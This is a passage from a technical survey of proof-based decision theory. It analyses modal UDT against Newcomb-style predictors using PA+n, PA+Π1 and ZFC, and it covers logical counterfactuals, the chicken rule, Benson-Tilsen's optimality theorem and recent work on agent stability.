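PA+100 cannot prove that the agent takes action 2, because the proof would have to hold at levels 100 and 101, where the agent still takes action 1. The argument that the first search fails relies on PA+100 being sound, but at level 100 PA+100 is inconsistent and "predicts" everything. PA+102 proves that the agent takes action 2, but if the environment consulted PA+102 instead, the agent would not settle on action 2 until level 104.

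The failed prediction costs the agent nothing, since no agent can get more than five dollars here. The second environment reverses the condition, so action 1 pays nothing if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and ten dollars otherwise.

| Level | First successful search | Action | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | PA+1: action 1 gives ten | 1 | nothing |
| 2 | PA+2: action 2 gives ten | 2 | five |
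| 3 | PA+3: action 1 gives five | 1 | nothing |
| 4 and above | PA+4: action 2 gives five | 2 | five |

This time PA+100 correctly proves that the agent takes action 2. But the agent gets five dollars, while an agent that always takes action 1 would get ten. To prove that action 1 pays ten, the first search would have to rule out a false prediction by PA+100, and PA+1 can't even prove that PA+100 is consistent.

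The second environment is the five-and-ten problem with a prediction, where the predictor uses PA+100. If the agent's first search used PA+101, it would find the proof and the agent would get ten dollars. LaVictoire's condition excludes this. Making m larger than the number of searches was supposed to make the predictor reliable, but it also prevents the agent's systems from proving that the predictor's system is consistent.

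PA+1 even proves "if I take action 1, I get nothing", although every agent that takes action 1 gets ten. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* analyses the same kind of mistake in a universe with no predictor. Action 1 pays ten dollars if PA is consistent and nothing if it isn't, and action 2 pays five. An agent that searches for a PA proof that action 1 pays ten, and takes action 1 only if it finds one, ends up taking action 2. PA's proof that action 1 pays nothing starts by assuming that the agent takes action 1. The agent's search must then have succeeded, which implies that PA is inconsistent. The post calls this reasoning causally backwards, because the search causes the action. This universe is fair, however, so adding one consistency axiom fixes the agent.

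Newcomb's problem is itself a counterexample to the first part of the conjecture. With a PA+100 predictor, the escalating agent does this:

| Level | First successful search | Action | Second box | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | PA+1: one box gives $1,001,000 | One box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 2 to 100 | PA+2: both boxes give $1,001,000 | Both boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 101 | PA+2: both boxes give $1,001,000 | Both boxes | empty | $1,000 |
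| 102 | PA+3: one box gives $1,000,000 | One box | empty | nothing |
| 103 and above | PA+7: one box gives nothing | One box | empty | nothing |

The agent takes one box, as it should under the second part of the conjecture, but PA+100 can't prove this, so the box is empty. The agent got $1,000 when the predictor used plain PA, so it does worse here against the stronger predictor. Replacing 100 with a larger number only moves the last three rows up.

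### A predictor with all true Π1 statements

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests a predictor with a different kind of strength, one that uses PA+Π1, which is PA with every true Π1 statement added as an axiom. A Π1 statement says that every number has some property that a finite calculation can check. For example, "PA is consistent" is a Π1 statement because it says that no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. "This program never stops" is also a Π1 statement.

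No algorithm can list these axioms, since such a list would show which programs run forever. A predictor needs a halting oracle to recognise them, and a second-level oracle to determine whether PA+Π1 proves a given sentence. A second-level oracle determines whether a program that consults a halting oracle ever stops.

PA+Π1 correctly predicts every modal agent, because the agent's action depends only on which of finitely many proof searches succeed. If a search succeeds, some number codes the proof it finds, and PA proves that the number does so. If a search fails, "no number codes such a proof" is a true Π1 statement and therefore an axiom of PA+Π1. From these results, PA+Π1 proves which action the agent takes. It never proves a wrong prediction, since all its axioms are true.

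This repairs the first part of the conjecture but not the second. Suppose the second environment uses PA+Π1 in place of PA+100, and consider a case where PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. The agent's first search then succeeds, so it takes action 1. The consistency of PA is a true Π1 statement in that case, so PA+Π1 contains PA+1 and proves everything, including that the agent takes action 2. Action 1 therefore yields nothing. PA+1 can't prove that this case is impossible, so in reality the first search still fails and the agent takes the five.

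### When the agent can prove that the predictor is right

An agent could rely on the predictor if its own system proved that PA+Π1 predicts correctly. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is strong enough for this. The argument is in *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, a post by the LessWrong user orthonormal, who credits the idea to Jessica Taylor. It rests on a lemma: if φ is any combination of Π1 statements using "and", "or" and "not", then

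ZFC ⊢ φ ↔ "PA+Π1 proves φ".

1. From right to left, ZFC can define what it means for an arithmetical sentence to be true of the natural numbers. It proves that every axiom of PA+Π1 is true and that the rules of proof preserve truth. So if PA+Π1 proves φ, then φ holds.
2. From left to right, first rewrite φ as a series of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative joins Π1 statements and negations of Π1 statements by "and". If φ holds, at least one alternative holds, and it is enough for PA+Π1 to prove each part of that alternative.
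3. A part that is a Π1 statement is true, so it is an axiom of PA+Π1.
4. A part that is a negation says that some number lacks a checkable property. Since it is true, there is such a number, and PA proves by direct calculation that this number lacks the property.
5. PA+Π1 therefore proves the whole alternative, and φ follows from it. ZFC can carry out steps 2 to 4 as well.

ZFC is much stronger than the lemma requires. As an alternative, the post mentions PA plus axioms stating, for each formula, that whatever PA proves about it is true. Any proof of φ in PA+Π1 uses only finitely many Π1 axioms, and their conjunction is a single true statement π. PA then proves π → φ, the alternative's axioms imply that π → φ is true, and φ follows. No number of consistency axioms alone would be enough.

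Neither ZFC nor PA+Π1 contains the other. If ZFC is consistent, its consistency is a true Π1 statement, so PA+Π1 proves it, but ZFC can't. ZFC proves that everything PA+Π1 proves is true, which PA+Π1 can't prove about itself. ZFC has stronger general principles, while PA+Π1 can prove, for every program, whether it stops. When the systems have finite numbers of consistency axioms instead, one is always stronger than the other.

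#### The agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA+Π1

Suppose modal UDT searches for proofs in ZFC and uses a halting oracle to determine which searches fail. The predictor fills the second box if PA+Π1 proves that the agent takes one box. "The agent takes one box" is a combination of statements about whether ZFC proofs exist, so the lemma applies. ZFC proves that the second box is full if and only if the agent takes one box.

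For an agent that reasons in ZFC, this is the same as the fair version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor runs the agent. The earlier level table for that version applies with ZFC in place of PA, so the agent takes one box and gets the million.

The post assumes that ZFC is consistent to get this result, but the result needs a slightly stronger assumption. At level 1, ZFC is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, and the agent takes both boxes. This case cannot arise if ZFC proves only true statements about numbers, as is usually believed.

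When the predictor used plain PA, no true axiom could get modal UDT the million, because the agent could prove whatever the predictor could. Here the predictor's proof relies on facts that ZFC can't prove: that searches in ZFC for a proof of getting $1,001,000 fail. The predictor can therefore prove that the agent takes one box, even though the agent can't prove it.

#### The agent uses PA+Π1 and the predictor uses ZFC

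Now exchange the systems, so that the agent searches for proofs in PA+Π1 with a second-level oracle, and the predictor fills the second box if ZFC proves that the agent takes one box. The lemma now applies to the statement "the second box is full", which says that a certain ZFC proof exists. So ZFC proves that PA+Π1 settles whether the box is full. ZFC can then reason about the agent as follows:

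- If the second box is full, PA+Π1 proves that it is, and therefore that taking both boxes gives $1,001,000. PA+Π1 does not prove that taking one box gives this amount. If it did, the agent would take one box and get $1,000,000, which would make the proved statement false. So the agent takes both boxes.
- If the second box is empty, PA+Π1 proves that taking both boxes gives $1,000. No earlier search can succeed, because the agent would then get an amount that an empty second box rules out. So the agent again takes both boxes.

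ZFC therefore proves that the agent takes both boxes. The predictor leaves the second box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000 from the same predictor.

The agent has the predictor's consistency as an axiom. Its difficulty is that "ZFC does not prove that I take one box" is also a true Π1 statement. The agent can prove that the second box is empty without first settling its own choice, so it treats the prediction as a fixed fact.

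Infinite computing power on both sides makes the proofs cleaner but isn't essential. *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* follows an earlier version in which one side has a halting oracle and the other searches only proofs up to a fixed length. A bounded agent that uses ZFC takes one box against an unbounded predictor that uses PA. The agent's run is finite, so PA can trace it step by step, and ZFC proves that PA's prediction will be correct. If the two swap proof systems and search limits, the agent, now unbounded, takes both boxes and finds the second one empty. According to the post, the same contrast appears when both searches are bounded and one bound is much higher than the other.

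## What "optimal" is measured against, and which agents can achieve it

The optimality theorems for fair problems compare modal UDT with other agents facing the same problem. A different standard is whether modal UDT itself would have done better by taking another action.

The two standards give different results on agent-punishing problems. On the problem built against it, modal UDT does worse than a constant agent, so it fails by the first standard. But the problem punishes whichever action modal UDT takes, so modal UDT would still have got the second-best outcome if it had taken the other action, which means it did as well as it could by the second standard.

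Fallenstein calls the first comparison a physical counterfactual, since one could replace the agent in the problem with another. The second is a logical counterfactual, because a modal agent's formula and the problem's formula determine its action, which makes any other action mathematically impossible. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein writes that physical counterfactuals are easier to analyse, but that logical ones seem to be the ones that matter.

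Comparing an agent with rival agents is easier than comparing its action with the actions it didn't take, because each rival has a definite outcome that one can calculate. Comparing actions requires a rule for what would follow from an action the agent does not take. The truth of an "if" statement isn't enough to settle this, because every statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, then X" is true when the agent doesn't take the action.

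### When an action "leads to" an outcome

Fallenstein's rule relies on what PA can prove. Let A₁, …, Aₘ be the closed formulas for the agent's action, and U₁, …, Uᵣ those for the outcome it gets. Action i *leads to* outcome j if

1. PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, and
2. PA does not prove ¬Aᵢ.

The second condition excludes implications that PA can prove only because it can refute their "if" part. It also ensures that each action leads to at most one outcome. If PA proved both Aᵢ → U₁ and Aᵢ → U₂, it would prove ¬Aᵢ, since two outcomes never occur together.

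In a level table, action i leads to outcome j if the agent takes action i at one or more levels and gets outcome j at every level where it takes action i.

The definition can fail to give an answer in two ways. If PA proves ¬Aᵢ, the agent doesn't take action i at any level, so there are "not enough counterfactuals" to judge the action by. If the agent takes action i at several levels with different outcomes, PA doesn't prove that Aᵢ implies any particular outcome, so the counterfactuals are "ambiguous".

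*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, gives an example that shows why the first case needs a warning. The actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the agent always takes Low. One might run modal UDT's search to find out what this agent should have done. PA proves that the agent does not take Med, so it also proves "if the agent takes Med, it gets 3". If the search tries Med before High, it recommends Med. Fallenstein's definition gives no answer for Med or High, so the failure is at least visible.

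There may be no answer. After one substitutes a constant agent into a problem, the formula for an outcome might be ⊤ ∧ (⊥ ∨ ¬⊤). The formula doesn't show which symbols came from the agent, so one can't tell which ones to change.

For an ambiguous case, suppose that action 1 is best if PA is consistent and action 2 is best otherwise. Modal UDT using PA takes action 1 at level 0, where it gets the second-best outcome, and at level 2, where it gets the best, so action 1 doesn't lead to a single outcome. The agent takes action 2 at all other levels and always gets the second-best outcome, so action 2 leads to the second-best outcome.

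### Modal UDT judged by its own alternatives

Fallenstein calls an agent and its universe *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome. The agent is then optimal by the second standard if no other action leads to a better outcome than the action it takes.

Modal UDT using PA is optimal in this sense whenever the pair is fully informative. Let t be the best outcome any action leads to.

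1. PA proves Aₛ → Uₜ for some action s, so the search stops at outcome t at the latest.
2. Suppose it stops at action i and outcome j. PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, and since the pair is fully informative, PA does not prove ¬Aᵢ. So action i leads to outcome j, and j can't be better than t.
3. The search therefore stops at t. The agent takes action i, and because PA is sound, it gets t.

This leaves out some cases where modal UDT succeeds. In the problem that pays ten dollars for action 1 and five otherwise, modal UDT takes action 1 at every level and gets the ten dollars, but the question of what action 2 would pay then has no answer. Fallenstein therefore calls a pair *sufficiently informative* if it is fully informative or if PA proves Aᵢ → U₁ for some action i, where outcome 1 is the top-ranked outcome. An agent also counts as optimal if it gets outcome 1.

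With these definitions, modal UDT is optimal on every sufficiently informative pair. The fully informative case is already proved. In the other case, at least one search for outcome 1 succeeds, so the agent stops searching at that outcome and, by soundness, gets it.

For modal UDT, only ambiguity can make a pair insufficiently informative. If PA proves ¬Aᵢ for some action, it also proves Aᵢ → U₁, so the second condition holds.

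The proof never uses extensionality, so the result also covers problems with predictors. But Fallenstein calls the result rather trivial, because the same proofs determine both which action modal UDT chooses and whether that action counts as optimal. A mistake in those proofs therefore affects the choice and the standard in the same way.

The table compares the two standards for modal UDT using PA.

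| Problem | Action 1 leads to | Action 2 leads to | Agent gets | As good as any other agent? | As good as its own alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dollars for action 1, five for action 2 | ten | no answer | ten | yes | yes |
| The problem built against this agent | second-best | second-best | second-best | no | yes |
| $100 for action 1 if PA is consistent, $50 for action 2 | nothing | $50 | $50 | no | yes |
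| Action 1 best if PA is consistent, otherwise action 2 | no answer | second-best | second-best | no | no verdict |

Either verdict is defensible in the second row, but in the third row the definition is wrong. Every agent that takes action 1 gets $100, yet by the definition action 1 leads to a payoff of $0. Modal UDT takes action 1 only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent and the action doesn't earn the $100. The definition assigns an outcome to both actions, so the mistake is not apparent. Fallenstein's own example of this failure is the five-and-ten problem with a prediction.

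### Allowing extra axioms in the definition

A comment under *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes a broader definition, in which action i leads to outcome j if, for some true closed formula φ, PA+φ proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ but does not prove ¬Aᵢ. A reply adds that it is enough to let φ be one of the consistency axioms ¬□ⁿ⊥.

The level calculation, however, gives different answers for the two versions. The agent takes each action other than its actual one at only finitely many levels, and a true φ can rule out any finite set of levels. If any true φ is allowed, such an action leads to every outcome it has at any of those levels. Consistency axioms rule out only the lowest levels, so with them the action leads only to the outcome at the highest level where the agent takes it.

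Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for PA proofs shows the difference. Suppose modal UDT tries one-boxing first and takes both boxes by default. It takes one box at levels 0 and 3, getting $1,000,000 at level 0 and $0 at level 3. With arbitrary axioms, one-boxing leads to both outcomes, but with consistency axioms it leads to $0, which is what an agent that PA can't predict would get for taking one box.

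Neither version corrects the third row of the table. The agent takes action 1 at only one level, so no axiom can reveal a different outcome for it.

A stronger agent does help there. Suppose the agent and the definition of "leads to" both use PA+φ, where φ contains the outcome table of a fair problem. Then each action leads to its true outcome unless the agent gets outcome 1 anyway, and the two standards always agree.

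### The chicken rule

The second condition in the definition of "leads to" holds automatically for an agent that takes any action it can prove it will not take. This is the *chicken rule*, also known as "playing chicken with the universe". Vladimir Nesov worked it out in 2011, and the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies it before doing anything else:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
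2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves the agent gets if it takes that action. If some action has none, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

If PA is sound, the agent never acts in the first step. If PA proved that the agent avoids some action, the agent would take such an action, so PA would have proved something false. PA therefore can't rule out any action, and the agent finds no spurious payoffs in step 2.

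This argument needs more than consistency. Suppose the agent has two actions and uses PA with the false axiom □⊥, which is consistent. The axiom holds only at level 0, where every search succeeds and the agent takes action 1. The system therefore proves that the agent does not take action 2, and the agent finds this proof and takes action 2.

Modal UDT has no such first step, but Soares and Fallenstein explain that it follows the rule implicitly. If PA proves that the agent avoids some action, the agent's search for the top outcome succeeds. PA can therefore rule out one of the agent's actions only if the agent gets the top outcome anyway.

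With the explicit rule, PA can never rule out an action, even when the agent gets the top outcome. Suppose we add the rule to modal UDT and return to the problem that pays ten dollars for action 1:

| Level | First successful search | Action | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "I don't take action 1" | 1 | ten |
| 1 | "I don't take action 2" | 2 | five |
| 2 and above | Action 1 gives ten | 1 | ten |

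The agent still gets ten dollars, but PA can no longer prove that the agent takes action 1. This does no harm here, but it would in LaVictoire's universe 1, which gives the good outcome only if PA proves that the agent takes action 1. Ordinary modal UDT gets the good outcome in that universe, but the version with the explicit rule does not.

Benson-Tilsen had other doubts about the rule. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge on purpose, and it might not keep the rule if it could edit its source code. The rule is hard to adapt to an agent that uses probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework for probabilities over logical statements, this may give the action only an infinitesimal probability.

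Readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested ways to do without the rule. One was to count an implication as spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part. Slepnev answered that one can alter a proof system to make chosen proofs longer, so the agent's behaviour would depend on arbitrary details. Another was to suppose, only within the proofs, that every agent has a small chance of acting at random. Slepnev objected that all copies of the agent would have to act at random together, which is unrealistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

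### Why the best agents must play chicken

In the 2014 paper on search orders, Benson-Tilsen showed that a simple kind of agent can guarantee the best result only by playing chicken or doing something equivalent. A later theorem by Benson-Tilsen extends this to a much wider class of agents.

The universe now returns a numerical payoff, which may have infinitely many possible values. The agent can be any algorithm, but it can learn about the universe only by asking whether PA proves statements of the form "if I take action a, the payoff is u". It must also halt for every possible pattern of answers.

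The theorem's analysis also assumes that the universe is *transparent*, meaning that for every action there is a payoff for which PA proves that if the agent takes the action, it gets that payoff. For each action, PA then proves this implication either for exactly one payoff or, when it proves that the agent does not take the action, for every payoff.

A *simple* universe looks up the agent's action in a fixed list of payoffs. The theorem states that if an agent of this kind gets the highest available payoff in every simple universe, it must do the following:

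- It plays chicken against every action in turn. That is, it takes the action it has reached if PA proves every payoff for it.
- Once it has checked every action in this way, it takes the one with the highest provable payoff.

The first action it checks is always the same, but the order of the rest may depend on the payoffs it has already learned.

#### The proof for two actions

Let X be the action the agent takes when PA proves every payoff for both actions, and let Y be the other action. Consider the pattern of answers in which PA proves only the true payoff for X but still proves every payoff for Y. An agent that plays chicken would take Y here. Suppose instead that the agent takes X again.

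1. Assume that PA proves the agent does not take Y. Then PA proves every payoff for Y.
2. For X, PA proves either every payoff or only the true one. The agent takes X in both cases, so it does not take Y.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2, since it can work out what the agent does with any particular pattern of answers. So PA proves "if it is provable that the agent does not take Y, then it does not take Y".
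4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take Y, and since PA is sound, the agent takes X.

This argument does not depend on Y's payoff. The agent therefore takes X even in a simple universe where Y has the higher payoff, so it is not optimal.

#### More than two actions

For more actions, Benson-Tilsen gives a procedure that predicts what the agent does:

1. Find the action the agent takes when every payoff is provable for every action.
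2. Replace the answers about that action with its true payoff alone, and find what the agent does now.
3. Continue until an action comes up for the second time. The agent takes that action.

For modal agents, this is another way to describe the level calculation. At level 0 everything is provable, and each later level removes the spurious payoffs of the action taken at the previous level. If one action is taken at two levels before every other action has been taken at least once, the agent never takes the missing actions, however high their payoffs are.

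#### What the theorem leaves room for

Modal UDT gets the best outcome in simple universes with a finite list of outcomes, but it doesn't always play chicken. In the ten-dollar problem, for example, it takes action 1 at every level. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof relies on a universe where the neglected action pays more than the agent gets, and no such universe exists if the agent already gets the highest payoff on the list. This exception doesn't arise when payoffs have no upper limit.

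The limit on what the agent may ask is essential. Benson-Tilsen points out that without it, if the payoff depends only on the action, an agent could ask what other agents get, such as those that always take the same action. The agent would then never find a spurious proof about itself and would not need to play chicken.

Such an agent would be using the first standard to choose its action, which can go badly outside fair problems. In proof-based Newcomb, for example, the agent could search from the highest payment down for one that PA proves some constant agent gets. PA proves that the constant one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and proves no higher payment for either constant agent, so the agent takes one box. But PA can't prove that the searches for $1,001,000 fail, so it can't prove that the agent takes one box, and the box is empty.

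Benson-Tilsen gives a different reason for the limit. Suppose two agents both use UDT, and the first may reason freely about the universe's code. It might conclude that the best policy for UDT is for any agent in the second's position to give the first all its resources. Benson-Tilsen calls such an agent delusional. An agent that can ask only how its own actions relate to payoffs can't reason this way.

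The assumption about halting may be stronger than necessary. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether some agent could be optimal in every simple universe without halting on patterns of answers that never occur.

Transparency is the more serious restriction. If the universe contains a second agent that also searches for proofs, PA can't prove that any of that agent's searches fail. There may then be no action whose payoff PA can prove, so the procedure for predicting the agent can't start. Benson-Tilsen regards universes with several agents as the most interesting ones. An agent that is optimal in a larger class of universes still has to play chicken if that class includes the simple ones. But the theorem doesn't show how it should act in the others, or whether any agent is optimal there.

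### Stability as a criterion in recent work

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) is mainly about whether an agent would keep its own decision rule. Its agents maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs, and the criterion is that an agent should not strictly prefer to modify itself. UDT 1.1, which chooses its responses to all possible observations at once, meets this criterion under a single fairness assumption, that two policies have the same expected utility if they result in the same behaviour once all self-modifications have taken effect. Every policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good alternative that doesn't.

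UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so its choices can be badly coordinated. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. Demski and colleagues therefore add assumptions that exclude such cases and limit each self-modification to changing one response. The agent doesn't have to know which actions it will take later, but it must value its later choice as highly as if it did. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and count it as a weakness of the theorem. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces this assumption with a weaker one that allows an error that averages out to zero as the agent learns.

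Stability differs from both kinds of optimality. It concerns what the agent expects, so an agent with poor beliefs can be stable and still do worse than other agents. The fairness assumption also concerns expected utilities, whereas provable extensionality requires GL to prove that the outcomes are the same.

Proof-based agents have their own stability problem. Löb's theorem prevents an agent from trusting a successor merely because they share a proof system. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that the agent may only need to prove that its successor will have a proof of safety before it acts, without directly proving that the action is safe.

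Other recent proposals keep a standard of optimality but change what the agent maximises. *Geometric UDT* divides the agent's prior into hypotheses and treats the choice of policy as a bargain between them. The chosen policy maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains relative to an agent that updates on its observations.

Researchers also still use the comparison with other possible policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests learning agents on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor reads the agent's policy, including its probability of taking one box, and is right with a set probability between 50% and 100%. With the experiment's payoffs, two-boxing is optimal if the predictor's accuracy is below about 55%. The agents consistently found the optimal policy, but they had full information about the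 rewards. Modal UDT similarly needs a proof system that can establish the outcome table.
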